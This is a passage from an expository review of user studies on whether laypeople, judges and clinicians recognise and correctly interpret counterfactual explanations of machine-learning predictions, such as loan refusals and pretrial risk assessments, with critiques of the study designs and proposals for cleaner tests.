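| If Swann had asked for 26 months instead of 36, the model would have predicted adequate solvency. | "If", "had asked", "would have", and the real value |
| If the loan is for 26 months, the model predicts adequate solvency. | "If", which leaves open what Swann asked for |
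| Duration: 36 → 26. Solvency: insufficient → adequate. | The real value, though the arrow could also mean that somebody amended the record |
| 26 months: approved | Nothing |

The last two displays have no verbs, so readers can't use verb forms, the cue that nearly all the experiments with counterfactual sentences depend on. They can recognise these displays as counterfactual only if they know the facts, and a loan officer knows those only if the original application is in view. The officer has probably opened the file to find out what is true of this case, and "26 months: approved" looks like one of those facts. Celar and Byrne kept the full verb forms in their AI explanations, so their results cannot show how people read a display without verbs.

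Even the full sentence is more informative when it includes "instead of 36". From "If Swann had asked for 26 months" alone, a reader can infer only that the duration was not 26 months. Missing a train is the only alternative to catching it, but there are many alternatives to 26 months. The inference is weaker still when two features change. A reader who doesn't know the application can't tell from "If the loan had been shorter and the income higher" how far each value was from the real one.

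The psychological experiments are a poor basis for estimating how often such mistakes happen in practice. Participants read or heard short sentences, mostly about everyday matters, and usually knew the facts from general knowledge or from the text. Nothing depended on their answers. A loan officer has more reason to be careful than a student participating for course credit, but also has longer documents to read and other cases waiting. Neither the 48% from Thompson and Byrne's experiment nor the near-even split among Orenes and colleagues' listeners is a reliable forecast for Swann or the officer.

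These experiments also cover only half of what recognising a counterfactual explanation involves. Participants never had to distinguish a statement about a model from one about the world, and verb forms do not mark that difference. "If the loan had been for 26 months, Swann would have been solvent" has the same grammar as the sentence about the model's prediction.

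## Can non-experts identify a counterfactual explanation when asked?

Bove's experiment with Swann's loan refusal comes closest to showing non-experts a counterfactual explanation and asking them what it is. Part of the questionnaire was meant to check "whether participants understand that the provided information is a counterfactual example", and Xuan and colleagues describe the study similarly. Participants did fairly well, but they had read beforehand what they were about to see, and most of the questions did not test recognition.

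### Three versions of one refusal

Bove recruited 112 people aged 19 to 39 through a behavioural laboratory in Paris, all with little or no knowledge of AI or finance. He excluded one who turned out to know too much about these subjects and two who wrote fewer than five words in total in answer to the open questions, leaving 109. Each sat at a separate desk with a printed account of Swann's application and a computer that showed the refusal and its explanation.

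Participants saw one of three interfaces, assigned at random. Interface A had one card showing a counterfactual example, apparently the shorter loan. Interface B had 23 cards from DiCE, the explainer that looks for several different examples at once. Each card listed one or two features and their new values. Interface C had the same 23 examples with aids for comparing them. Its cards also gave the actual value, crossed out, and a label for how hard the change would be in real life. Participants could filter these cards, for instance to see only the most varied ones.

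With the interface still in front of them, participants judged statements attributed to Swann. They could agree, disagree or answer "I don't know". There were 14 statements of three types:

- Nature (four statements): what kind of information the explanation gives. In one, Swann thinks the system "proposes changes to be predicted as having an adequate solvency". In another, Swann thinks the display "indicates what variations can be made on his/her information" to get that prediction.
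- Effects (five statements): what the model would predict after a particular change, such as a loan of 20 months instead of 36.
- Specificity (five statements): how the examples compare, for instance that some changes are more feasible than others.

Participants then rated their satisfaction and answered two open questions about which changes would get Swann a better prediction and whether the explanations satisfied them.

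### Several examples beat one

| | A: one example | B: 23 examples | C: 23 examples with aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 (nature and effects) | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.0 |
| Correct answers out of 14 (all types) | – | 9.78 | 9.66 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who said they were satisfied | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| People who felt that no explanation had been given | 11 | 2 | 2 |

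People with one example could not compare examples, so Bove compared interface A with the other two on seven statements about nature and effects. Participants with 23 examples got about one more statement right than those with a single example (p = .003 for B, p = .01 for C), a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations for B. The comparison aids made no measurable difference to understanding. Across all 14 statements, the group that had them scored very slightly lower than the group without them.

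Every average satisfaction score was below the middle of the scale, and only the difference between A and C was statistically significant. In the abstract of the conference paper, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) report that having several examples improved both understanding and satisfaction. In the thesis, however, several examples without the aids did not significantly improve satisfaction.

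The thesis also contains a few inconsistent figures, though none affects the overall findings. It gives the size of group A as 35 at one point, but the satisfaction counts for the three groups are 37, 37 and 35, which add up to the correct total of 109. The p-value for the difference in satisfaction between A and C is .0009 in the table and .006 in the text. The table is probably right, because the reported test statistic, F = 11.82, gives a p-value of about .001 with groups of this size.

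### What people wrote in their own words

The open answers are less encouraging than the scores. In each group, only 12 or 13 people, about a third, showed that they fully understood that the suggested minimum changes would have led to a different prediction. This share was no higher with 23 examples than with one. Another 11 people in group B and 10 in group C partly understood this. Most of them named features that Swann should change but left out the new values. Two people in group A and one in group C did not see that the examples could explain the prediction.

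Many participants recommended changes that were not in the explanation (21 people in group A, 15 in group B and 11 in group C). One person in group A recommended a shorter loan but also told Swann to open a savings account, find a stable job and get a guarantor. Bove takes the difference between the groups as a sign that several examples leave less room for personal beliefs.

The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation for this. According to the chapter on the experiment, the open question was which examples participants would select to explain the outcome. In the appendix, the question is what strategy or changes they would recommend to Swann. Suggesting a guarantor does not help explain the model's output, but it is sensible advice for someone who wants a loan. If participants answered the question in the appendix, some of those who drew on their own beliefs may have understood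 the card well and thought that Swann needed more help than it offered. Participants who had 23 suggestions in front of them had less need to come up with their own.

For the same reason, more people may have fully understood than the third who showed full understanding. Someone who knows that 26 months would have been enough can still write "ask for a shorter loan".

Eight people in group B and seven in group C made the more definite mistake of combining changes from separate examples. One thought that Swann should borrow less, find a new position and wait ten years, although these changes came from three different cards, any one of which was enough. People who make this mistake may still know that all the values are hypothetical, but they have misunderstood how the examples relate to each other.

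The responses of the 11 people in group A who felt they had received no explanation are harder to interpret. One wrote, "I am not satisfied because there are no explanations provided". Perhaps this person mistook the card for data about the application. But someone who recognised the counterfactual could make the same complaint, because the card shows what would have changed the prediction but not why. Another of the 11 wanted to know which aspect of the application was problematic, which suggests they wanted reasons. Bove did not ask these people what they thought the card was, and their answers would have been more useful than their complaints.

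One satisfied participant in group B wrote that "we immediately understand which values we can change" to get the application accepted. The comment shows that this person saw the values as changeable, but it doesn't show whether they understood that the cards describe a model's prediction and don't guarantee what the bank will do. In the story, the bank's website refuses Swann because of the prediction, so it was easy to treat the prediction and the bank's decision as the same.

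### Does a good score show recognition?

Participants hardly needed to look at the screen to get the statements about the nature of the explanation right. The printed story ended by telling them that the explanations show Swann "changes that could have been made to his/her data" to improve the rating. Anyone who remembered or reread this sentence could agree that the system proposes changes. The experiment therefore shows what people can do with a counterfactual after being told what it is.

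The wording of the statements also helps participants. Only two of the four nature statements come close to testing recognition, and both already describe the values as "changes" or "variations". Of the other two, one is about whether the changes always concern the loan terms, and the other is about whether everything else in the application would also have to change, which is a question about sufficiency.

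Even the two relevant statements don't distinguish people who recognise a counterfactual from people who don't. A participant who believes the bank is offering Swann a 26-month loan would agree with both statements, because an offer proposes a change, and would get both right. So would someone who believes that borrowers with shorter loans are safer and that the model's prediction simply reflects this. The statements also contain the phrase "predicted as having an adequate solvency", so readers don't have to work out whether the explanation is about the model or about Swann.

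Participants never had to say in the questionnaire which loan duration was the real one. The statement about 20 months even gives the answer, since it includes the words "instead of 36 months". It is also unclear how to mark responses to this statement. If no card gave 20 months, the explanation didn't establish whether the statement was true, and a careful reader would answer "I don't know". The appendix lists the statements without the expected answers.

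The scores also measure things other than recognition. Bove combined the nature and effect statements into one score and left scores by question type to future work. A participant with the average score of 5 out of 7 made two mistakes, and these could have been on the only two statements that come close to testing recognition.

Someone who picks one of the three answers at random will average 2.3 out of 7 or 4.7 out of 14, and all the groups did much better than that. But "I don't know" is rarely the expected answer in a test like this, and someone who guesses between the other two will average 3.5 out of 7, only 0.66 less than Group A scored.

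We can turn this around and ask how many answers people knew. If a participant knows k of the seven answers and guesses the rest between "agree" and "disagree", the expected score is

k + (7 − k) / 2

Group A's average of 4.16 gives a k of 1.3. For groups B and C, k is 3.3 and 3.0. If people guess among all three options instead, these values rise to 2.7, 4.2 and 4.0. If they never guess and admit what they don't know, their scores equal the number of answers they knew. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but people with one example quite possibly knew fewer than half of the answers.

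The advantage of several examples may not reflect better understanding. Of the nine statements about nature and effects in the appendix, Bove counted seven that everyone was supposed to be able to answer, but does not list them. Four of the nine are hard to judge from a single card about the loan's duration. Three of these are that Swann would have got a better prediction with a loan rate of 22%, with a co-borrower, or as a non-foreigner. The fourth is that the proposed changes always concern the terms of the loan, which is true of one card about duration but false of a set that also includes age.

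If the appendix reproduces the questionnaire as participants saw it, only two of the nine statements were left out of the score, so at least two of these four must have counted towards it. People with 23 cards could look for the answers on the screen, while people with one card had to guess. Someone guessing between "agree" and "disagree" on two such statements would lose one point on average, which is the whole difference between A and B.

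Showing several examples could still help people recognise a counterfactual in a way that this questionnaire would not detect. A single card with "26 months" might be stating a fact about the application, but three different durations on three cards can't all be facts. The crossed-out values in interface C might also help, since they show the actual input next to the counterfactual one. The scores for B and C are not evidence against this, because participants in both groups already knew from the story that the values were possible changes.

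DiCE, the tool that generated the explanations, probably caused some of the dissatisfaction. Bove acknowledges that it was not well suited to the random forest and produced some surprising examples, including an unrealistically large change to the loan amount. Some examples raised Swann's savings and others lowered them. One participant, following a card, recommended reducing the bank balance to €200. People could understandably have doubted that they had read such a card correctly.

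Comprehension questions can miss a serious misreading. In the study by Yacoby and colleagues, some judges took hypothetical changes for real ones. When asked, all of these judges knew that the model would have recommended less restrictive conditions if the defendant had no earlier prison sentence, though some read the new recommendation from the wrong line. The researchers discovered the misreading only because they also listened to the judges thinking aloud.

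### Studies of text seldom ask

There seems to be no published study that asks non-experts directly whether the changed values in an explanation of a decision are real. Most user studies tell participants the answer before asking them anything. In *iFlip*'s user study, participants read a definition and an example of a counterfactual before they rated any, so the study didn't test whether they could identify one themselves.

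For *CREST* (2023), a method that writes counterfactual versions of texts, four doctoral students saw the original text with its correct label before they rated the altered versions. They knew that all the versions were alterations, but not which method had produced each one. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation for confusing events in a smart home. They also rated the two kinds of explanation for clarity and usefulness, but these ratings do not show whether they understood which part of a counterfactual explanation had actually happened.

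The evaluation in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) came a little closer to testing this. Five native speakers of English compared real biographies with versions in which a program had changed the person's gender. They judged which version was more readable and more grammatical, but didn't have to say which was real. For most of the methods used to change the gender, they had no significant preference for the original. With only five judges, small differences could have gone unnoticed, but the quality of the writing often seems to reveal little about which version is real.

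For *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations for end users, researchers showed people pairs of cases with different predictions and highlighted the features that differed. One participant expected that this "will make me remember the wrong thing". The guide warns that such examples can make people confuse similar cases, especially when the task is to recognise what something is. This is only one person's prediction about their own memory, but it fits the experiments in which people later remembered imagined actions as real ones. Someone could therefore recognise a counterfactual when asked on the spot but misremember it as a fact a week later, and a test that only asked them on the spot would miss this.

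### Which picture is the original?

Researchers who work with images have asked more direct questions, because they want to know whether the pictures their programs make look real. The closest question comes from *COIN* (2022), which presents a program that explains the answers of a system that answers questions about photographs. If the system says that a ball in a picture is red, the program tries to change the ball just enough to get a different answer. In an online survey, 94 people saw pairs of pictures with the system's answers and had to say which picture was the original.

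Participants chose correctly in 67.2% of cases and wrongly in 12.9%, and were unsure in the remaining 19.9%. Among the definite answers, 84% were right. This result looks decent but may overstate how well people recognise counterfactuals, because participants knew from the question that one of the two pictures was not original. Before seeing each pair, they had also seen the altered picture alone and judged whether it looked photoshopped. Only about 38% of all the pictures the program generated changed the system's answer, so many were not counterfactuals in the sense that matters here.

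Specialists can do much worse at spotting generated images when the images are more realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) generated photographs of the back of the eye. Their program could turn an image of a healthy eye into one that a classifier would label as diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, and could also do the reverse. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets of two real images and one generated one. Each set disappeared after 20 seconds.

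The ophthalmologists were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An older method left visible artefacts, and they spotted its images in about 90% of cases. They also did better than chance with cross-sectional scans of the retina, where the new method's images looked too regular.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether eyes had diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer. They agreed with the intended answer for 81% of real photographs and 78% of generated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked generated images that had already fooled most of the first group. Still, a specialist who saw such an image without a label would probably read it as a finding about the patient.

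People can recognise generated scans from details that have nothing to do with the disease. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* (2023) describes a program that shows how a person's retina might look at another age or if they had been born the other sex. Five ophthalmologists tried to tell 50 generated scans from 50 real ones, and were right 76.6% of the time on average. Two of them reached 98% and 94%, partly by looking at the background of the images. The other three must have averaged about 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

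These studies test whether people can see that a picture is artificial, which is only part of recognising a counterfactual explanation. A viewer may notice that a scan is generated without knowing that it represents what a classifier would call diseased. Users of an explanation would also normally see the patient's original image beside the altered one, but the eye specialists in these tests did not. Still, the results show that people can't rely on appearance to recognise a counterfactual. A number on a loan card, such as "26", has no artefacts to show whether it is real.

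### What a clean test would look like

A better test could use Swann's file and a card with "26 months" and "adequate solvency". The instructions would say that the card comes from the bank's computer system, without calling it an example, a change or a suggestion. The first question would be:

*What loan duration did Swann apply for?* 26 months / 36 months / I can't tell

This question has no "if" and doesn't reveal the actual value. Participants, like a loan officer, would need a way to find that value, such as the application form. The researchers should report the answers separately rather than adding them to a score for general understanding.

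Some of the files should contain real amendments, in which the applicant first asked for 36 months, then changed the request to 26, and the system reassessed it. Otherwise, a participant could get a perfect score by always choosing the older value or by assuming that anything on a card is hypothetical. With equal numbers of both kinds of file, either strategy would score 50%.

A second question would cover the other half of recognition, that the statement describes the model. Participants could judge separately whether the card tells them that:

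- the model would have predicted adequate solvency for a 26-month loan
- Swann would be more likely to repay a 26-month loan
- the bank will grant Swann a 26-month loan

Only the first statement follows from the card. The answer options should include one for statements that the card leaves open, as in Xuan and colleagues' test for over-interpretation. Otherwise, participants would have to call the second statement false, although it may well be true.

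Even these questions hint at the answer, because people asked which value is real will begin to wonder whether one of them isn't. Researchers could ask participants to describe the application in their own words before showing them the questions. If someone writes that Swann wants to repay the loan over 26 months, that remains evidence of a misunderstanding, whatever they answer later. A group that sees the file without the card would show how often people get the duration wrong through carelessness alone.

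## Do judges recognise counterfactuals while deciding cases?

Yacoby and colleagues wanted to know whether counterfactual explanations change how judges use a risk assessment, for instance by making them more cautious about a recommendation that one small change to the defendant's record would have altered. But the judges misread the explanations from the start, so the study showed more about whether they recognise counterfactuals than about its original question.

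### The risk assessment and the cases

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, an organisation that helps courts use the assessment, lists its nine risk factors. They include age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court. Each factor carries fixed points, which produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A separate flag marks a higher risk of arrest for a violent crime.

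According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, each local court system draws up a table that turns the assessment's scores into suggested conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision. Yacoby and colleagues treat the assessment and the table together as the model.

Four judges from a state in the Mountain region took part first, followed by four from a state in the Southwest. They had between 3 and 26.5 years of experience as judges, and all came from districts that already used the assessment, though without counterfactuals. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding an average of 4.4 cases. The charges and risk factors came from the records of an Iowa county, while the names, birth dates and races were invented. All the defendants were men charged with non-violent crimes.

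For each defendant, the judge read the charge, the risk factors, the two scores and a recommendation from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). After choosing one of these options, the judge pressed a button to see the counterfactuals and then chose again. The practice case was a man called Jay McGrath, for whom the model recommended D, release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. His display contained four changes:

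| Change to McGrath's record | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Failures to appear in the past two years: from two or more to one | D → B |
| Earlier prison or jail sentence: from yes to no | D → C |
| Age: from 23 or older to 21 or 22 | D → E |
| Pending charge at the time of the offence: from no to yes | D → F |

The first two changes appeared in a box on the left, for less restrictive recommendations, and the other two in a box on the right, for more restrictive ones.

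### The judges passed the questions and then misread the cases

Before deciding the cases, the judges read a tutorial on counterfactual explanations and answered three questions about McGrath's display. One asked whether the model would rate him less risky in a hypothetical situation where he had failed to appear only once. Every judge answered this question and the third correctly on the first attempt. Half needed a second attempt at the remaining question, after reading from the wrong line.

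When the judges saw counterfactuals for a defendant they had just ruled on, they mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about him. One judge, P8, saw two failures to appear changed to one and concluded that "he's only got one failure to appear". Hypothetical pending charges caused particular confusion. P8 wanted to know what the charge was, and P5 gave it more weight than a missed court date. These responses would be sensible for a real charge, but the model gives the same points for any pending charge, however serious.

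Displays with changes in both directions confused the judges further. P2 asked whether the defendant was the one in the left box or the right. P3 asked whether both of the listed changes had happened. P1 felt stuck because the two boxes seemed to call for different decisions and the form had room for only one. These judges noticed that the changes conflicted, which ought to have been a clue that they couldn't all be facts, but they blamed an unclear form and tried to work out which change was real.

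Yacoby and colleagues describe all of this as treating counterfactuals as facts, but the judges' remarks point to two different mistakes. P8 seems to have thought that the record had changed, and so missed that the value was hypothetical. P4 later reported feeling "supposed to assume that one of these risk factors had changed". P4 therefore knew that the change was a supposition, but thought the task was to decide the case of the altered defendant and missed that the counterfactual described the model. P4's mistake may be partly a product of the experiment, since judges aren't given exercises in court, but P8's could happen in any setting. The published remarks are too few to show how many judges made each mistake.

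The comprehension questions had not revealed either mistake, because their wording already marked the situations as hypothetical. In the cases, the judges had to choose conditions for a man while remembering, without being reminded, that the boxes in front of them described hypothetical situations rather than his actual one.

### What the judges did once corrected

When a judge seemed to be misreading a display, the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical illustrations of how the model worked. The judges then returned to their first decisions and stopped considering the counterfactuals. P6 asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" P8 felt even more certain that the first decision had been right.

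Yacoby and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals did not alter the judges' decisions, but this is true only of decisions made after the judges' mistake was corrected. Until then, the judges had been updating their decisions to fit the altered records. When P4 realised the mistake, P4 could not remember the answers given in the earlier cases, and said that the answers before and after each explanation should have been identical. A judge reading such a display alone in chambers would have had nobody to point out the mistake.

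The judges were not necessarily wrong to set the counterfactuals aside. Counterfactuals describe the model, so they matter to a judge only as far as the judge relies on the model. P7 claimed never to look at its recommendations in court and thought the assessment invalid for domestic violence cases. P6's question is reasonable for such a judge. It is less convincing for P2, who followed the model when its scores were very high or very low, or for P4, who tended to follow it for consistency when its recommendation was close to P4's own view. A judge who defers to a recommendation has a reason to care how easily it would have been different. Yacoby and colleagues also warn that people tend to underestimate how much an algorithm's advice affects them, so even P7 may have used the model more than P7 thought.

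P4 was the only judge who saw a use for the information. When the researchers asked about a change that would move the recommendation by several levels, P4 said it would raise doubts about the assessment and questions about why it was so sensitive. This is close to what the researchers had hoped for. But P4 also said that a jump from B to E would raise the concern that the original recommendation "is not restrictive enough". A judge who knows that the change never happened could therefore still impose stricter conditions on a defendant because of it.

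Large jumps can also have a simple cause. A pending charge and a recent failure to appear each count towards both scores, so either can change the recommendation a lot, as they did for McGrath. The lists of factors and points are public, so answering P4's question about the assessment doesn't require a counterfactual.

P4 also suggested using sensitive factors to decide what to ask about in court. If the recommendation depended on an old failure to appear, for example, the judge could ask the lawyers whether the defendant had since been through treatment and changed their life. Clinicians in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) similarly agreed that counterfactual predictions from a system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, would guide their choice of laboratory tests. Hypothetical values are easier to accept in that setting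 because the result of a test that nobody has run yet is still unknown, whereas a defendant's criminal record is already established.

### Fuller training for the second group

The researchers had told the first four judges what the explanations were but not how to use them, to avoid influencing their decisions. After seeing the results, they gave the second four a live presentation. It described counterfactuals as versions of the same defendant "that aren't true" and suggested two uses. If a defendant had only just turned 23, the judge could consider what the model would have recommended for someone slightly younger. If the defendant had a good excuse for missing court, the judge could consider the recommendation for someone with fewer failures to appear. The researchers then asked the judges to explain the boxes back to them.

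The second use does not work very well with McGrath's display. A judge who wanted to disregard both of his missed court dates would find a recommendation for one missed date but not for zero.

The judges in the second group asked more questions during the training and understood the explanations sooner than the first group had. All four could summarise what the explanations meant. But like the first group, they still mistook the changes for facts when deciding cases, and they ignored the counterfactuals after learning that these were hypothetical.

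This shows that someone who can explain a counterfactual display may still not recognise one a few minutes later. The training may still have helped the second group make fewer mistakes, but Yacoby and colleagues present both groups' results together and don't count how often each judge misread a display or needed correcting. Any difference between the groups would also be hard to attribute to the training, because they came from different states.

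### Doctors and nurses

The closest parallel comes from cardiology. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure, using a model that estimates a patient's risk from seven laboratory values. All 15 saw three kinds of explanation for the same patient, including a table with three counterfactual examples, one per row. Although they had received a brief introduction to how to read each explanation, six at first read the rows as a time series.

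Haas and colleagues don't say what these six thought the series contained. If they took the rows for three successive blood tests, they mistook hypothetical values for measurements, much as P8 did with the missed court date. If they took them for stages of a future recovery, they knew the values weren't real and misunderstood only how the rows were related. Either way, they interpreted the rows as the kind of information they were used to getting. Several cardiologists said elsewhere in the interviews that changes over time matter more to them than single values, and judges are used to records that somebody has updated.

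The participants' opinions of the explanation would not have revealed the misreading. Twelve of the 15 said that the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction, so at least three of the six who misread the table must have been among them. Some may have been referring to what they understood after the interviewer corrected them.

This is a reason to be cautious about a larger study that reported no misreadings. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The counterfactual explanations showed the patient's actual values as blue lines and the hypothetical ones as dotted red lines. On average, participants agreed that they understood these explanations, rating them 0.67 on a scale from −2 to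 +2, compared with 0.88 for feature importance. Plotting both sets of values in one chart may well have made them easy to tell apart. But participants only rated their own understanding, and a clinician who mistook the red lines for later readings could sincerely have given a high rating. Of the 62 people who began the survey, 23 did not finish it, and they may have been the more confused ones.

Other studies of professionals have recorded only preferences. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed three explanation formats to four perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. The perfusionists preferred a decision tree to a counterfactual written out in words, but this doesn't show how they interpreted the counterfactual. No published study seems to show whether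 loan officers make the same mistake as the judges.

### Why did the judges misread the display?

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was responsible. Law students learn to ask whether a plaintiff would still have been hurt if the defendant had behaved more reasonably. Such a counterfactual changes what somebody did in the events being judged. The explanations instead changed a criminal record, which the defendant could no longer alter, to show how a model would have responded. The judges' behaviour was very consistent and persisted after the fuller training, which suggests a cause that is harder to correct than unclear instructions.

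However, one of the researchers' own examples counts against this view. In employment discrimination cases, judges consider whether a manager would have made the same decision if a fixed characteristic of the employee, such as race or gender, had been different. This has the same structure as a counterfactual explanation, with the manager in place of the model, so judges evidently have the concept they needed.

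People without legal training also struggle with counterfactuals. The heart specialists did, and so did the participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), who decided on loans with help from an AI system and understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. P6's objection may also be common outside the courts. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, laypeople read that an app would have suggested migraine if the user's scalp and jaw had not hurt. The researchers suspect that some readers simply thought that the user *did* have those pains. They had no direct evidence of this, but it would be the same reaction as P6's.

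Another possible cause is that, after each display, the judges were asked which conditions they would now choose "given this new information". People generally assume that what they have just been told is relevant to the question that follows, and new information that arrives before a judge reconsiders a defendant's release is normally evidence about that defendant. It was therefore natural to read the boxes as evidence, which would explain why so many of the judges' queries were about which version of the defendant they were deciding on. But the screen also contained clues to the right reading. The button that opened the explanation was described as giving additional information about the *model*, and the text above the boxes was an instruction to answer about the original defendant.

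Asking about the model might have led to fewer misunderstandings. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions by a model. Each counterfactual was an animation that gradually changed the patient's X-ray. Compared with traditional explanations, counterfactuals raised the radiologists' confidence in correct findings of disease by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and barely changed it for false alarms. This would be expected if they were using the images to judge the model, but the effect is tiny and a study with two readers is weak evidence. The choice of question also cannot fully explain the misunderstandings, because nobody asked the heart specialists to revise a decision.

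The display may also have misled the judges. The text above the boxes used the word "hypothetically", but the entries did not. They were worded as increases in the recommendation if a pending charge "changes from" no to yes, which might also describe an amendment to a file. The numbered options in two boxes looked like a form to fill in. The judges had also used the assessment for years without counterfactuals, when every entry about a defendant's record was a fact. But the display also had several cues that should help. Each entry gave the actual value next to the hypothetical one, the full record was on the same page, and the judges had just answered questions about an identical layout.

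The wording of the question seems to best explain the judges' first reactions, especially P4's. Legal training better explains their later reactions, when they understood the counterfactuals and saw no place for them in a decision about a real person. But Yacoby and colleagues tested only judges, with one display and one question, so the study cannot separate these causes.

### How far the result reaches

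A result of eight out of eight leaves a lot of room for error. Even if the judges had been a random sample, it would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share as low as 63%. The sample was not random, because the researchers approached judges directly and through other participants, in only two states. The cases were invented and nothing depended on the decisions. Thinking aloud may also have changed how the judges worked, or failed to capture how they really reasoned. Yacoby and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent about the extent of the misreading. They write in one place that judges "almost always" took the changes for real ones, and in another that all eight did.

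The study is therefore much better evidence that experienced judges *can* make this mistake than of how often they would make it at work. Even the possibility is serious, because in McGrath's display a single imaginary pending charge was enough to change the recommendation from supervised release to no release. A judge who took that charge as real could cause the wrongful detention that Yacoby and colleagues warn of. The mistake could also favour a defendant who had missed court twice, if a judge believed he had missed it only once.

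In a hearing, a defence lawyer could object as soon as the judge mentioned a charge that did not exist. P4 pointed out that judges also make release decisions on paper, without lawyers present to tell them more about the defendant. A misreading would be much harder to catch in those decisions.

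## What do readers wrongly infer from a counterfactual explanation?

An applicant who reads that the model would have approved a 24-month loan may understand that the 24 months are hypothetical and still draw false conclusions. The most tempting one is that the loan's duration mattered more than any other factor.

### The same explanation from different models

The loan model that served earlier to show how explainers search approves an application if

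0.04 · income − 0.05 · months ≥ 0

with yearly income in thousands of pounds. For someone who earns 30 and asks for 36 months, the nearest approved input by the summed distance is "24 months". Suppose that a second bank's model approves an application if

0.02 · income − 0.05 · months + 0.6 ≥ 0

At the second bank, the applicant again scores −0.6 with 36 months and 0 with 24, so the explainer returns the same explanation. Yet each extra thousand pounds of income adds only half as much to the score as it does at the first bank.

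The difference matters if the applicant considers any change other than a shorter loan. To keep the 36-month term, they would need an income of 45 at the first bank and 60 at the second. If their income rose to 45 and they reapplied, the second bank would refuse them again, with a score of −0.3.

Duration outweighs income in both models, measured by how far one spread of each feature moves the score (0.6 against 0.4 at the first bank, and 0.6 against 0.2 at the second). When a model is a plain weighted sum, an explainer that minimises the summed distance changes whichever feature moves the score furthest per spread. A reader who took the changed feature for the most important one would therefore be right about these two banks, but could not tell from the explanation how much more it counts.

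But readers seldom know what kind of model or explainer they are dealing with. Let a third bank approve an application if

0.08 · income − 0.05 · months − 1.2 ≥ 0

A change of one spread in income now moves the score by 0.8, more than the 0.6 for duration, and an unrestricted explainer would suggest an income of 37.5. If the bank has set the explainer to keep income fixed, because few people can raise theirs quickly, the applicant will again read "24 months", and nothing in the sentence will show that income was excluded.

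Readers could sensibly infer that a changed feature is the most important one if a person were giving the explanation. A loan officer who gives one reason for a refusal normally gives the main one, whereas an explainer selects a counterfactual by its distance from the original case. Xuan and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias causes the mistake, with people who see that a feature affects a prediction then assuming that it has the largest effect.

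### How often do people read importance into a counterfactual?

Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read about a home health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, for 101 participants and a single decision tree for the other 99. Xuan and colleagues chose these simple models so that they could check every explanation against the model.

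Each participant saw four kinds of explanation in random order, each about a different person and disease:

- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall.
- Decision surface: a map of how one person's prediction changes with two of the features.
- Model architecture: the model itself, as an equation or a tree diagram.
- Counterfactual: a sentence with values from FACE, the explainer that picks its examples from existing records.

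In one version of the counterfactual, the person read that with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29, "you would have been predicted with low risk". A note below described this as the smallest change to the two values that would reverse the prediction.

Participants then judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information made explicit in the explanation. For the counterfactual, some participants read a true statement, that glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 would have left the result unchanged. Others read a false one, that a BMI of 29 would have changed the result without any change in glucose. The second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in this person's result. The explanation did not specify this, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

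| Explanation | Judged the explicated statement correctly | Saw that the other statement could not be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Counterfactuals did significantly better than each of the other three explanations on the second statement. The comparison with the decision surface is the fairest, because participants judged the same claim about BMI and glucose for both. For the other two explanations, they judged different claims, such as whether raising someone's BMI and age would raise their predicted risk.

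Someone who picks among the three answers at random will be right a third of the time on either statement, and in a group of 200, 39% is not clearly above that. But people seem reluctant to answer "cannot infer", which they chose 1.875 times on average in eight questions, although it was correct in four. Someone who guesses but picks "cannot infer" only that often will get 23% of the unspecified statements right and 38% of the explicated ones. Participants did about 15 points better than that on both statements about counterfactuals, though many still misread them.

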